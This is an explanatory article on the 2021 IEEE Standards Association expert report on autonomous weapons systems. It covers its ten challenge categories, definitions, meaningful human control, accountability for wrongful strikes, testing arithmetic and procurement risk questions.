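# The IEEE Standards Association's 2021 report on the ethical and technical challenges of autonomous weapons systems

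## Who wrote the report and what it set out to do

*Ethical and Technical Challenges in the Development, Use, and Governance of Autonomous Weapons Systems* is a report that an independent group of experts published in May 2021. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) had convened the group in 2020. IEEE SA is the standards-writing arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the main international professional body for electrical engineers, and is best known for technical specifications such as the one behind Wi-Fi. States had already agreed on some general principles for autonomous weapons, and the group set out to identify what makes those principles hard to follow for the people who design, buy, test and use the weapons. The group sorted the difficulties into ten categories and took no side on whether states should ban the weapons.

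### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

Under the most common definition, an autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This wording comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute uses nearly the same words in SIPRI (2025). Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, quote the ICRC definition as the usual one, though they doubt that such weapons form a class at all. People still decide to build the weapon, switch it on and send it somewhere, but nobody picks out the particular ship or vehicle it attacks.

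Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discusses several American ones in its 2021 paper *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. CAPTOR, a mine that entered service in 1979, sat anchored in deep water, listened for submarines by sonar and released a torpedo at a hostile one. The Patriot and Aegis air defense systems can engage incoming missiles on their own while an operator watches and can override the system. The Pentagon classifies a heat-seeking missile as only semi-autonomous because someone chose the target before firing. It classifies a bomb that scatters 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles the same way, because a person chose the group, even though each submunition finds its own vehicle to hit.

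International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, sort the relevant rules into limits on weapons and ways of fighting, duties to review new weapons and give legal advice, and frameworks for holding states and individuals responsible for violations. These rules do not ban autonomy as such. The University of Queensland's *Holding autonomy to account* (2021) cites a consensus among states that IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapon systems", including autonomous ones. It is much less clear what the existing rules require of a weapon that picks its own targets.

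### The UN talks and the eleven principles

States have debated autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty for restricting conventional weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. They agreed in 2013 to take up the subject, started meeting in 2014 and set up a formal group of governmental experts at the end of 2016. They were concerned that weapons would come to operate without enough human control, and that nobody would be clearly accountable for an unlawful killing. Righetti et al. (2018), writing for the ethics committee of IEEE's robotics society, recount how ten nongovernmental organizations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and demanded a preemptive ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons.

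It was uncertain whether anyone had yet used an autonomous weapon against people. The Queensland article, from September 2021, cites a UN panel's report on an autonomous armed drone in Libya as a sign that the weapons had arrived. Two months later, Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek (2021), in *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems*, wrote that there did not yet seem to be public reports of lethal deployments.

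The talks moved slowly, partly because, as CNAS notes, states could not agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. In 2019, however, they adopted eleven guiding principles. The first is that IHL applies in full. Under several others, humans remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons, accountability cannot pass to a machine, and the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. States also called for legal review of new weapons, safeguards against hacking and acquisition by terrorists, and risk assessment during design, testing and deployment. They agreed that policymakers should not describe the technology as though it were human, and that nothing they adopted should hold back its peaceful uses.

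Each principle is a sentence or two long, and none contains a number, a test or a procedure, which leaves many design decisions open. For example, after the Gulf War of 1991 the US military developed LOCAAS, a munition that could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy any target whose signature matched one in its library, mainly missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to CNAS, leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, and that it rose with the size and length of the search. A data link to an operator would have helped, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something new to attack. An engineer on such a project could agree that humans must remain responsible and still not know how large a search area to allow or whether to include the data link.

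By 2020 many people had noticed this gap. SIPRI (2020) saw the central problem as the type and degree of human control that is necessary "in practice". It had worked on the question with the Red Cross and held a two-day expert workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Brazil's diplomats had similar concerns. FUNAG, a foundation of the Brazilian foreign ministry, produced a volume from a February 2020 seminar at a naval college in Rio de Janeiro, which opens with a working paper on "operationalizing" the guiding principles.

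States had given their expert group 20 days of meetings in 2020 and 2021 to recommend a "normative and operational framework" in time for a review conference in December 2021 (Human Rights Watch, 2021), but the pandemic disrupted this work. The IEEE SA experts published their report while the official group was still supposed to be deciding what to recommend. States had still not agreed on a treaty in March 2026, when the Red Cross was urging them to adopt a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026). It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and it would restrict all others.

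### The expert group and the standing of its report

IEEE SA asked the group what makes it hard, ethically and technically, to act on the principles that states and others had set out for these weapons, and how those difficulties might affect the way the weapons are developed and governed, according to *How Can We Make Sure Autonomous Weapons Are Used Responsibly?* (2022), an article in a series for readers of *IEEE Spectrum*, the institute's magazine. The article also explains why an engineering body should get involved. Diplomats mostly ask whether it is legal for a machine to decide to take a life, which raises the more basic question of whether anyone can trust the machine to do what they expect. If engineers cannot solve the technical problems, the answer to both questions is probably no.

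Miracchi and colleagues cite the report as the work of "E. Bloch et al." The full list of authors appears to be Emmanuel Bloch, Ariel Conn, Denise Garcia, Amandeep Gill, Ashley Llorens, Mart Noorma and Heather Roff. The names are in alphabetical order, so Bloch being listed first isn't evidence that he led the work.

The group's members had varied backgrounds. Gill, an Indian diplomat, had chaired the CCW's expert group in 2017 and 2018, so he knew first-hand what states could and could not agree on. Garcia is a political scientist who works on arms control. Llorens, an engineer, had run artificial intelligence research at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does a lot of work for the US military. Noorma came from industry. The International Centre for Defence and Security's *Mart Noorma* (2019) lists him as science and development director of Milrem Robotics, an Estonian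 maker of unmanned ground vehicles. Roff had compiled an international database of weapons with some autonomous capability, which she discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Conn, who interviewed her for that piece, is a science writer with degrees in English, physics and geophysics who, according to GESDA's *Ariel Conn*, has also given statements on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations. People with these backgrounds were unlikely to agree on a ban, and a list of shared problems may have been about the most they could agree on.

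Sources differ slightly on who produced the report. Conn now leads a later body, the IEEE SA Research Group on Issues of Autonomy and AI in Defense Systems, and her biography at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) includes the 2021 report among the publications "from this effort". The Research Group's own white paper, IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), instead credits "a predecessor independent group under IEEE SA auspices". The white paper is more exact, and it fits *IEEE Spectrum*'s account of an expert group that IEEE SA convened in 2020. That group wrote the report, and the Research Group later took up the work. The biography is best read as loosely describing both stages, in which Conn took part, as one project. The leadership also changed between them, as HCSS (2024) names Ingvild Bode, a scholar of war and international norms who is not listed as an author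 of the 2021 report, as co-chair of the Research Group.

The report's independence matters for anyone who wants to quote it, because its judgments belong to the people who wrote it and do not commit IEEE or its members to any view of autonomous weapons. Miracchi and colleagues fairly describe its origin when they call it a contribution that IEEE SA "commissioned", but they plainly did not think it committed IEEE to a view. Writing six months after it came out, they were trying to get IEEE's robotics society to work toward a position that its executive committee could endorse, and they argued that a consensus of the whole discipline would carry weight that ad hoc groups of experts lack.

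The report is a white paper, not a technical standard, despite its publisher's name. A Standards Board authorizes each IEEE standard as a project and must approve the result, which then runs on a ten-year lifecycle before revision or withdrawal. IEEE SA's white papers are separate from this process. Its page for the report's successor, IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, lists no active standards and no projects to develop one. Manufacturers cannot certify weapons against the 2021 report, and defense ministries are not required to follow it.

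### The ten categories

The authors' ten categories run roughly as follows. The note beside each one describes the kind of difficulty at stake.

1. Common language: engineers, lawyers, officers and diplomats use words such as "autonomy" in different senses, often without noticing.
2. Human control: people need enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, to answer for what it does.
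3. Legal obligations: someone has to turn the general duties of IHL into specific ones for a designer, a tester or a commander.
4. Robustness: a system should keep working as intended when conditions change or an adversary interferes with it.
5. Testing and evaluation: militaries want proof before they deploy a weapon, and nobody has standardized tests for one that goes on learning in the field.
6. Risk assessment: developers and commanders have to estimate how a weapon might fail and how much harm would follow.
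7. Operational constraints: small platforms carry limited computing power, and they may have to function lawfully after losing contact with their commanders.
8. Data: the images and signals that train a system can carry biases into its choice of targets.
9. Procurement: different organizations often design and program the components, and the buyer has to answer for how the parts behave together.
10. Nonmilitary use: police forces, border agencies or criminals may get hold of the same technology, in settings where the law of armed conflict does not apply.

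Some of these restate the guiding principles in a more practical form. Human control, legal obligations and risk assessment have obvious counterparts among the eleven principles, and robustness has a partial one in the call for safeguards against hacking. Data has no counterpart, and procurement comes up only indirectly, in the duty to review the legality of a new weapon when a state acquires it. Data and procurement take up much of a program manager's time but seldom concern diplomats, and they are probably on the list partly because the group included engineers and an arms manufacturer's scientist.

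The philosopher Miracchi and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, a political scientist and a roboticist, read the categories as ten "roughly sequential steps". They put clear technical definitions first, because nobody can state a specific legal obligation without them. Those obligations then support guidelines for designing, developing, testing, operating and verifying the weapons. Each step also needs a different mix of people, from international lawyers to specialists in human-machine interaction, so the group wanted to respond to the report with interdisciplinary workshops.

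This reading fits the first few categories well. If two governments mean different things by "human control", a rule that requires it will bind them to different things. The later categories follow the sequence more loosely. Testing comes after legal obligations on the list, but a commander has to know how the weapon behaves to judge whether an attack would be proportionate, so the legal question depends partly on test results. Procurement is ninth, although a ministry signs the contract, and fixes much of what the weapon will be able to do, long before anyone uses it. Nonmilitary use is hardly a step at all, since a border agency could buy the technology at any point. The order is only rough, as the Penn description says, and a team that finished each category before starting the next would soon have to go back.

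## Definitions, human control and responsibility

The first three categories in the 2021 report are common language, human control and legal obligations. They raise three questions whose answers depend on one another: which weapons a rule on autonomy covers, what people must know and be able to do when they use such a weapon, and who is responsible when it kills the wrong person.

Even the word "autonomy" is ambiguous. Philosophers and lawyers call an agent autonomous if it makes its own choices and can answer for them, while engineers call a machine autonomous if it carries out a task without someone directing it at that moment. Lundgren and Wood (2026) draw this distinction in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* and, for the engineering sense, quote a 2013 work by Heather Roff, who later helped write the 2021 report. They also note that NATO's glossary counts personnel as part of a "weapon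 system", so under that definition the human crew could be part of an autonomous weapon.

### Three weapons and one definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains its definition of an autonomous weapon in its 2026 position paper. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something such as heat, weight, movement or a radio signal, and it applies force when the readings match a general target profile. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. A weapon can meet this definition without using artificial intelligence.

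An anti-personnel mine qualifies as an autonomous weapon because, once a soldier has buried and armed it, whoever steps on it sets it off, whether that is an enemy soldier or a child. A mine that a soldier detonates by remote control does not qualify, because a person picks the moment and the victim. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. In 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. The ICRC wants a new treaty to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people. Unless that treaty made an exception for mines, any of those three countries that signed it would also be accepting a ban on anti-personnel mines.

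Harpy, an Israeli drone, also qualifies. It circles over an area, searches for radar emissions and dives into the source with its warhead. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of signal but not the particular radar. This is legally an easier case than the mine because a military radar is a military target by nature and is unlikely to lose that status between launch and strike. But its surroundings can change, for example if the enemy parks a truck-mounted radar beside a block of flats. The ICRC holds that the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.

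That duty depends on what counts as one attack, and lawyers disagree about this when a single launch can lead to several strikes. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. A commander may weigh the combined military gain of several strikes only if they serve a common purpose, such as disabling an air defense network. Otherwise, the gain from each strike must justify the civilian harm it causes.

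Software that recommends targets falls outside the definition. It might analyze drone footage and intercepted calls and rank buildings for attack, but a person gives the order. The law of war still requires that person to do everything feasible to verify the target. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons would add nothing to that duty. It would regulate a crew that sends a Harpy against a radar in an empty desert, but not an officer who spends a few seconds approving each name on a machine's list. Conn and colleagues warn that such software could greatly increase civilian deaths while regulators focus on other systems. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025) also recommends that states take account of the risks AI brings to any decision to use force.

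The UN expert group has since agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons. According to Lundgren and Wood, it covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator's intervention. They think this is still far too broad. A system that shoots down missiles would count, for example, because falling debris can kill people on the ground.

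### Regulating capabilities instead

Ariel Conn, who also co-wrote the 2021 report, has since joined Zena Assaad and Catherine Tessier in arguing against treating autonomous weapons as a class. People usually classify weapons by munition (nuclear or conventional), delivery system (a bullet from a gun or a bomb from a plane) or purpose (anti-aircraft), but engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. A modern weapon may navigate, avoid obstacles and identify targets on its own, and it is hard to say which of these functions makes it autonomous rather than human-controlled. The label is also a poor guide to danger, because it can cover both a robot that plans its own path, which few people object to, and one that picks out human targets by their faces, which many people object to.

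The law on mines counts against part of this argument. Conn and colleagues include landmines among the classes of weapons that states have banned or heavily regulated. But in 1997 states banned mines that a person sets off by contact or presence, whatever explosive the mines contain. States can evidently write a workable rule based on how a weapon is triggered. The argument is stronger for complex systems, in which many functions interact and an error in one can spread to others.

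Conn and colleagues propose two kinds of database instead of defining a class of weapons. A public international database would describe each capability, its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. Each weapon's developer would also keep a longer, mostly confidential database of the system's components and the risks at every stage from design to deployment.

The report uses facial recognition as an example, and its public entry distinguishes three ways to use it in targeting. A weapon might fire only after confirming that the person in front of it is a particular individual. A loitering munition might search a public place for one face. Or a weapon might attack everyone who shares some characteristic, such as wearing glasses. In each case, if nobody verifies the match, the weapon may attack the wrong people.

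The developer's entry is mostly a list of questions. Designers have to ask why anyone needs to target individuals rather than facilities, and whether the training data represent the people the weapon will meet. Buyers may negotiate changes to the original requirements, which can introduce vulnerabilities. Testers have to check whether the system can tell that someone is wounded or surrendering, and whether a disguise defeats it. Trainers have to prepare operators for moments when the system gives a clear result but they have doubts. Commanders have to decide before the system recognizes anyone, which makes sense only if nothing important changes in the meantime.

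One of the testers' questions is what a recognition rate of 96% means. Suppose it means the system flags 96% of wanted people and ignores 96% of everyone else. In a crowd of 10,000 that includes ten wanted people, it would flag about ten wanted people and 400 others, so only about 2% of its alerts would be correct.

A database like this can help a ministry understand what it is buying and whom to question when something fails, but it can't settle whether any weapon should use facial recognition to target people. In their entry, Conn and colleagues note that the same drone could help its owner target a terrorist or help a dictator terrorize citizens, but they don't choose between the two possibilities. The ICRC would prohibit the weapon because it targets people directly. Someone also has to decide which capabilities count as high-risk and how much error is too much, and governments that can't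 agree on a treaty will probably disagree about that too.

Lundgren and Wood accept autonomous weapons as a category but doubt that one definition can serve every purpose. The usual wording is so broad that it could include an assault dog, or a chatbot that selects foreign users and sends them propaganda. Read strictly, it could also exclude a weapon with a temporary fault, since a broken weapon can't select anything. Narrower definitions can exclude too much. Britain's defense ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to announce that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Some scholars require that the weapon be able to learn and change during use. Lundgren and Wood object that such a weapon would almost certainly be illegal already, so adopting this definition would settle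 the argument in advance.

They start instead from a base definition: a machine-based weapon system that, when it works properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Users then add the terms they need, such as the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, whether the weapon targets people or objects, and whether it moves or operates in a swarm. Harpy would be described as a mobile weapon against objects, and the mine as a fixed weapon against people. Targeting software could be described as an autonomous system that does not itself engage targets. This would help drafters say exactly which systems they mean. States would still have to choose the terms for a treaty, and a government that wants to keep a particular weapon can push for terms that exclude it.

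### What counts as human control

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament organization, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Roff, who worked on the idea with him from 2014, recounts its history in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, written after a 2024 conference in Vienna. Moyes wanted people to control each attack. An operator would have adequate information about the context and take a positive step to start the attack, and the people who planned and carried it out would be accountable. A later list by Article 36 (2016) adds predictable, reliable and transparent technology and a chance to intervene in time. Article 36 acknowledged that the list doesn't settle how much control is enough.

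To meet these requirements, operators have to know what the weapon is set to target and who else is in the area. They also need enough time to check the machine's assessment against another source, and the authority to stop the attack. Lacking any one of these can make the others useless. For example, an officer who sees a bus approaching the target with a minute to spare can't save it if only headquarters may abort the strike.

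Human control is weakest when the weapon will fire unless somebody objects. A strike that needs approval cannot go ahead until the operator acts, whereas an operator who can only veto it must quickly find a reason to overrule a machine that is usually right. Psychologists call the tendency to defer in such situations automation bias. Conn and colleagues see the same danger in facial recognition, where a supervisor may trust a match too readily.

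Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, distinguished five levels of control in guidelines he wrote for the UN talks in 2018:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software chooses the target, and a person has to approve it.
4. Software chooses the target, and a person has a limited time to veto it.
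5. Software chooses the target and attacks with nobody involved.

Sharkey's example of the time-limited veto is the Patriot missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review later found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained the crews to trust the software. The case shows that a veto may provide little control if the crew has learned not to use it. It is weaker evidence for slower procedures in general, because a crew that deliberates over every incoming missile may be killed before it decides. Approval can also become a formality, since an analyst who accepts hundreds of recommendations a day is formally at the second or third level but may exercise no more judgment than the Patriot crews did.

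Roff thinks meaningful human control consists of the processes and rules that people set up before, during and after a war, including the rules on who may delegate which decisions to whom. In her view, people who look for control at the trigger misunderstand the idea. Nobody has ever had physical control over a weapon after releasing it, whether a slingstone or a nuclear missile. Insisting that a person push the button could also lead an army to use an unguided mortar where a more accurate weapon would do less harm. She sees little difference between meaningful human control and "appropriate human judgment", the phrase the United States prefers, because both leave the legal duties with people.

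She is right that an archer can't call back an arrow, but the archer has usually chosen someone to shoot at, while the user of an autonomous weapon has chosen only a kind of target. The rules and preparations have to make up for what the user doesn't know, which is a reason to want both Roff's institutional controls and some of Sharkey's controls at the console, at least when there is time for them.

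Roff also reports that Moyes privately called his phrase a "political concept", meant to get states negotiating. It helped do that, but ten years later Roff thought it had brought little clarity. The journalist and researcher Arthur Holland Michel also criticizes the vocabulary in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (2026), where he describes a dozen years of diplomacy as "a series of widening circles". He favors "mindful human control", which directs attention to the mind of the person making a lethal decision. This fits the Patriot case well, since the crews had a veto but were not in the habit of questioning the machine. The new phrase could prove as vague as the old one unless a treaty included some way to tell whether operators are being mindful, such as limits on how many targets one person may approve in an hour.

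### Who answers for a wrongful strike

The UN guiding principles rule out blaming the machine, but they do not say which person to blame. Some critics of autonomous weapons fear that there may be nobody. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it.
2. Autonomy spreads the knowledge and the control among designers, buyers, commanders and operators.
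3. In some cases nobody's share is large enough.
4. In those cases, nobody is responsible.

In a hypothetical case, an anti-radar drone destroys a civilian weather radar and kills two technicians. The engineer who compiled its library of signals years earlier did not know where it would fly. The official who bought it accepted the library without asking for an update. The commander relied on an old map that showed only military radars in the area. The operator had lost the data link by the time the drone dived. Each contributed to the deaths, and each can plausibly say that somebody else was better placed to prevent them.

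The usual reply is that people can be responsible for their own part without controlling the final strike. Conn and colleagues draw on the chain of responsibility model, in which everyone who deals with a system has a duty to take reasonable steps to keep their own activities safe. After an incident, investigators examine the system's whole life to find who failed in that duty, much as they do after a mid-air collision. IEEE's 2024 white paper maps human decisions across a weapon's lifecycle for a similar purpose. In the radar case, the engineer should have recorded which civilian signals the library might confuse with military ones, and the official should have asked about them. The commander should have checked for civilian radars and planned for a lost link, and the operator should have reported the loss at once.

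This reply is most convincing when applied to commanders. If the ICRC is right that they must judge every possible strike before activating the weapon, a commander who can't foresee what it might hit has no right to launch it. Launching it anyway is a violation, so the commander can't use that lack of knowledge as an excuse.

Assigning duties does not entirely solve the problem. If everyone took reasonable care and the drone still hit the weather radar, the deaths were an accident, and armies have accidents with ordinary weapons too. Cases where several small lapses add up to a grave harm are harder to deal with. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an engineer's carelessness about a signal library will seldom amount to either. The state remains responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces, but that does little to satisfy someone who wants a person to answer for the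 deaths. Investigators would need the developer's records to establish even the small lapses, and Conn and colleagues expect those records to stay mostly confidential.

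## Predictability, testing and the conditions of use

A commander can foresee what an autonomous weapon might hit only if someone has already found out how it behaves. Three of the remaining categories in the 2021 report, robustness, testing and risk assessment, concern how to get that knowledge. The categories on operational constraints, data and procurement mostly concern why the knowledge may be wrong or out of date. The last category, nonmilitary use, covers the technology's use in settings where different law applies.

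### Why the behavior is hard to predict

A weapon's sensors, communications and computers often come from different companies, so the whole weapon can fail even when each part works as its maker promised. For example, a camera maker might release software that sharpens images at dusk. If a second company trained its recognition program on the older, softer images, the program might mistake hard-edged shadows for vehicles, and a third company's fire-control software might act on the mistake. Investigators may struggle to find the cause afterward because, as Conn and colleagues note, the parts of such a system don't always affect one another in direct or linear ways.

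Battlefield conditions may also differ from the training data. Developers who train a program on pictures of tanks know how accurate it is on similar pictures, but much less about how it handles a tank under snow, behind netting or half burned out. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), which describes work on fail-safe design, lists inadequate models of the environment, natural stresses and worn components among the causes of failure. A lens scratched by months of sand, for example, produces different images from those the program was trained on.

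Adversaries make these problems worse. An enemy will jam a weapon's signals, feed it false ones, set out decoys and try to break into its software, whereas few people gain anything by making a self-driving car crash. In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC adds unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, and concludes that these conditions make autonomous weapons "inherently less reliable" in war than in peacetime. An enemy who discovers what causes a failure can also trigger it repeatedly, even if it would rarely happen by accident.

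Finally, the weapon itself can change. Any software update may introduce bugs, and a weapon that learns in the field can change without an update. The *IEEE Spectrum* article warns that users would find such changes much harder to track, and that new information could even shift a system away from its original goals. A successful hack also changes the weapon, and it is unclear what test would reveal the hack or how a user would know to run one. Armed forces can avoid some of these problems by freezing the software before deployment, but the software then goes out of date as the enemy changes its equipment.

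### How much testing is enough

The November 2022 *IEEE Spectrum* article says that standardized testing for autonomous weapons "simply doesn't exist". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) had already explained that conventional tests cannot cover every possible input, and that there were no specific standards for checking these weapons continuously. It also cites a Pentagon advisory study that found existing methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts".

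Since the report, IEEE has approved a project, in September 2023, to define levels of autonomy for unmanned aircraft and guide the evaluation of their capabilities, and published its standard on fail-safe design in 2024. Both deal with autonomous machines in general. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires realistic testing, and new testing if a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, but it sets no pass mark. Two executives, Randy Yamada of Booz Allen Hamilton and Tom Schaefer of Shield AI, complain that the Pentagon still lacks common definitions and protocols, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Defense Executives Urge DOD to Set Clear Standards for Autonomous Systems*. Their companies sell defense technology and would benefit from standards that suited their products, but the complaint is plausible, since there still seems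 to be no common procedure for testing a weapon that selects its own targets.

A worked example, which does not come from the 2021 report, shows how demanding such a procedure would be. Suppose an army will accept a munition only if it attacks a wrong target in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. Testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, each trial would succeed with probability 0.999, and all *n* would succeed with probability 0.999^*n*. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the testers need

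0.999^*n* < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

They therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need a total of about 4,700. If a program can afford only 100 live trials and all of them succeed, the results show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%.

This arithmetic assumes that the weapon stays the same as the version that achieved the 3,000 successes. If an update changes only the radio, engineers can argue that most of the evidence still applies and repeat a small selection of trials. If developers retrain the recognition program, any of its answers might change, so it's hard to say which trials they could safely skip. An army that retrained the program every month and repeated the full test each time would need 36,000 trials a year.

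The arithmetic also holds only if the trials resemble actual use. Suppose 5% of wartime missions take place in fog, the testers never flew in fog, and the weapon picks a wrong target in one in ten foggy missions. Even if it never fails in clear weather, its overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 200, which is five times the limit. Another 3,000 trials in clear weather would not reveal this. An enemy who learned of the weakness could also use smoke to create fog-like conditions in more than 5% of missions.

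Simulation lets testers run millions of trials. But a simulator contains only what its builders know about the world, and if they forget to include fog, the trials won't show how the weapon performs in it. Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they will occur. Testers can vary the light, the terrain and the decoys until the simulated weapon makes a mistake, then check on a test range whether the real one does the same.

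### What a commander has to foresee

IHL does not set a maximum failure rate. It prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. It also prohibits using an otherwise lawful weapon indiscriminately. In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) examined how states interpret these rules for autonomous weapons and convened 27 legal experts in Stockholm. They found wide agreement that the people legally responsible for using a weapon must be able to reasonably foresee and limit its behavior and effects. Users therefore need to know something about how the weapon works and how it will interact with its surroundings. States disagree about how much knowledge is enough and how far in advance users can make these judgments.

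Test results inform two decisions. Before a state adopts a weapon, its lawyers have to decide whether anyone could use it lawfully. If trials show that the weapon can't tell a tank from a bus in any conditions, probably no one could. Later, a commander has to decide whether to use the weapon in a particular attack. The ICRC holds that the danger to civilians depends on the weapon's reliability in the specific circumstances of use, so a test report that gives only an overall success rate helps little. The commander needs to know where the testers flew, in what weather, and which other objects were around.

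Suppose a munition that recognizes armored vehicles has passed 3,000 trials in a desert, and a commander wants to use it in a farming district during the harvest. Nobody has tested how it responds to combine harvesters. The commander could limit the search area to a stretch of road without farm traffic, have an operator approve each strike, or choose another weapon. Launching it across the whole district based on the desert trials would be hard to defend, because they provide no evidence about the vehicles most likely to confuse it.

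The value of testing to the commander also depends on an unsettled legal question. Bruun and colleagues report that some lawyers think a "specific military objective" can be a class of targets, while others think that for an autonomous weapon it must be one particular target. On the first view, a commander with good test data might lawfully send the munition after any tank in a valley, but on the second, even a perfect test record would not make that attack lawful. States also disagree about whether unpredictability is itself a reason to prohibit a weapon, and several argue that it depends too much on context. In support of their point, a weapon that behaves erratically may be dangerous near a town but harmless in mid-ocean, provided someone has confirmed that the area is empty.

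Users can't learn from testing who or what will come near an autonomous weapon, just as they can't with a mine. Armed forces have mostly dealt with this by restricting where and how they use the weapons. According to the ICRC, they generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and operators supervise almost all of them in real time. These limits reduce the range of situations a weapon can meet, so a modest number of trials covers more of them. The ICRC fears that newer uses, including offensive loitering munitions, a wider range of targets, and swarms, will erode the limits. Testers of a swarm would also have to examine how its members react to one another.

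### Risk as a list of questions for buyers

Seven months after the IEEE SA report, the US Navy's research center, the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), published a much longer treatment of risk, *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) extracted 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They removed duplicates, concerns that autonomy did not create, and any that nobody could measure, test or otherwise act on, then sorted the remaining 565 into 13 groups. The groups overlap heavily with the ten categories in the IEEE SA report. Both lists start with common vocabulary and include testing and human control.

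The main difference is that CNA wrote every concern as a question that a buyer can turn into a contract term. One question is whether the system can recognize symbols that mark protected people and objects, such as a red cross or red crescent. In a contract this becomes a requirement that the system "shall recognize" them, and a supplier whose product fails generally doesn't get paid. Stumborg and colleagues want the Pentagon to require every autonomous system it buys to have features that support ethical use. For each system, a program manager would discard the irrelevant questions and turn the rest into either "threshold" requirements, which the system must meet, or "objective" requirements, which it should meet if there is money.

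Commanders would use the same list before an operation. For example, they would ask whether the system can report a malfunction to its operator. If the enemy might jam the link, the report could fail to get through, and the commander would have to reduce the risk, accept it or leave the system behind.

The questions on testing address many of the problems above. Did the testers push the system until it failed, so that operators know its limits? Did they check simulated data against real data? If the system overwrites part of its software after receiving new sensor data, will they repeat the tests on the new version? Stumborg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every configuration in every scenario, because the number of configurations is practically infinite. The question about overwritten software is a good one, but there is no time to retest a weapon that rewrites its software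 during a mission.

CNA calls its questions "measurable and testable", but some are hard to measure or test. A requirement to recognize a red cross means little until someone specifies the distance, the light, how much mud may cover the emblem and how often the system may miss it. Once the contract includes a number, testers again have to run thousands of trials. Other questions are even harder to measure, such as whether all commanders understand that a narrow AI system can be brittle, failing abruptly outside the conditions it was built for.

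The list also leaves out part of a normal risk assessment. CNA did not rank the questions, reasoning that their importance depends on the operation and that how often a question comes up is a poor guide to its importance. For example, only two of the documents discussed whether a system could recognize surrender. It makes sense not to rank the questions in general, but someone still has to estimate how likely each failure is and how many people it could harm, since a munition that misses its target could hit an empty field or a full bus.

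When a program manager drops a requirement to save money, Stumborg and colleagues expect the commander who receives the weapon to deal with the remaining risk. The commander may choose to risk losing a drone, but the law does not allow a commander to accept an attack that will foreseeably cause excessive civilian harm. Dropping the requirement may therefore leave the armed forces with a weapon they can rarely use.

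### Lost links and captured machines

Small platforms can compensate for their limited computing power by doing some of the computing elsewhere. In their facial recognition example, Conn and colleagues list cloud storage and outside computing infrastructure among the components a weapon may rely on. Such a weapon could lose contact with its supervisor and part of its ability to identify people at the same time.

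Losing contact also has legal consequences. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Nobody can do this remotely while the link is down, so the commander has to decide before launch whether the weapon will carry on, circle, return or destroy itself if it loses contact. The safest choice depends on the weapon. A ground robot can usually stop safely, but if a ship's missile defenses stop during an attack, the crew may die.

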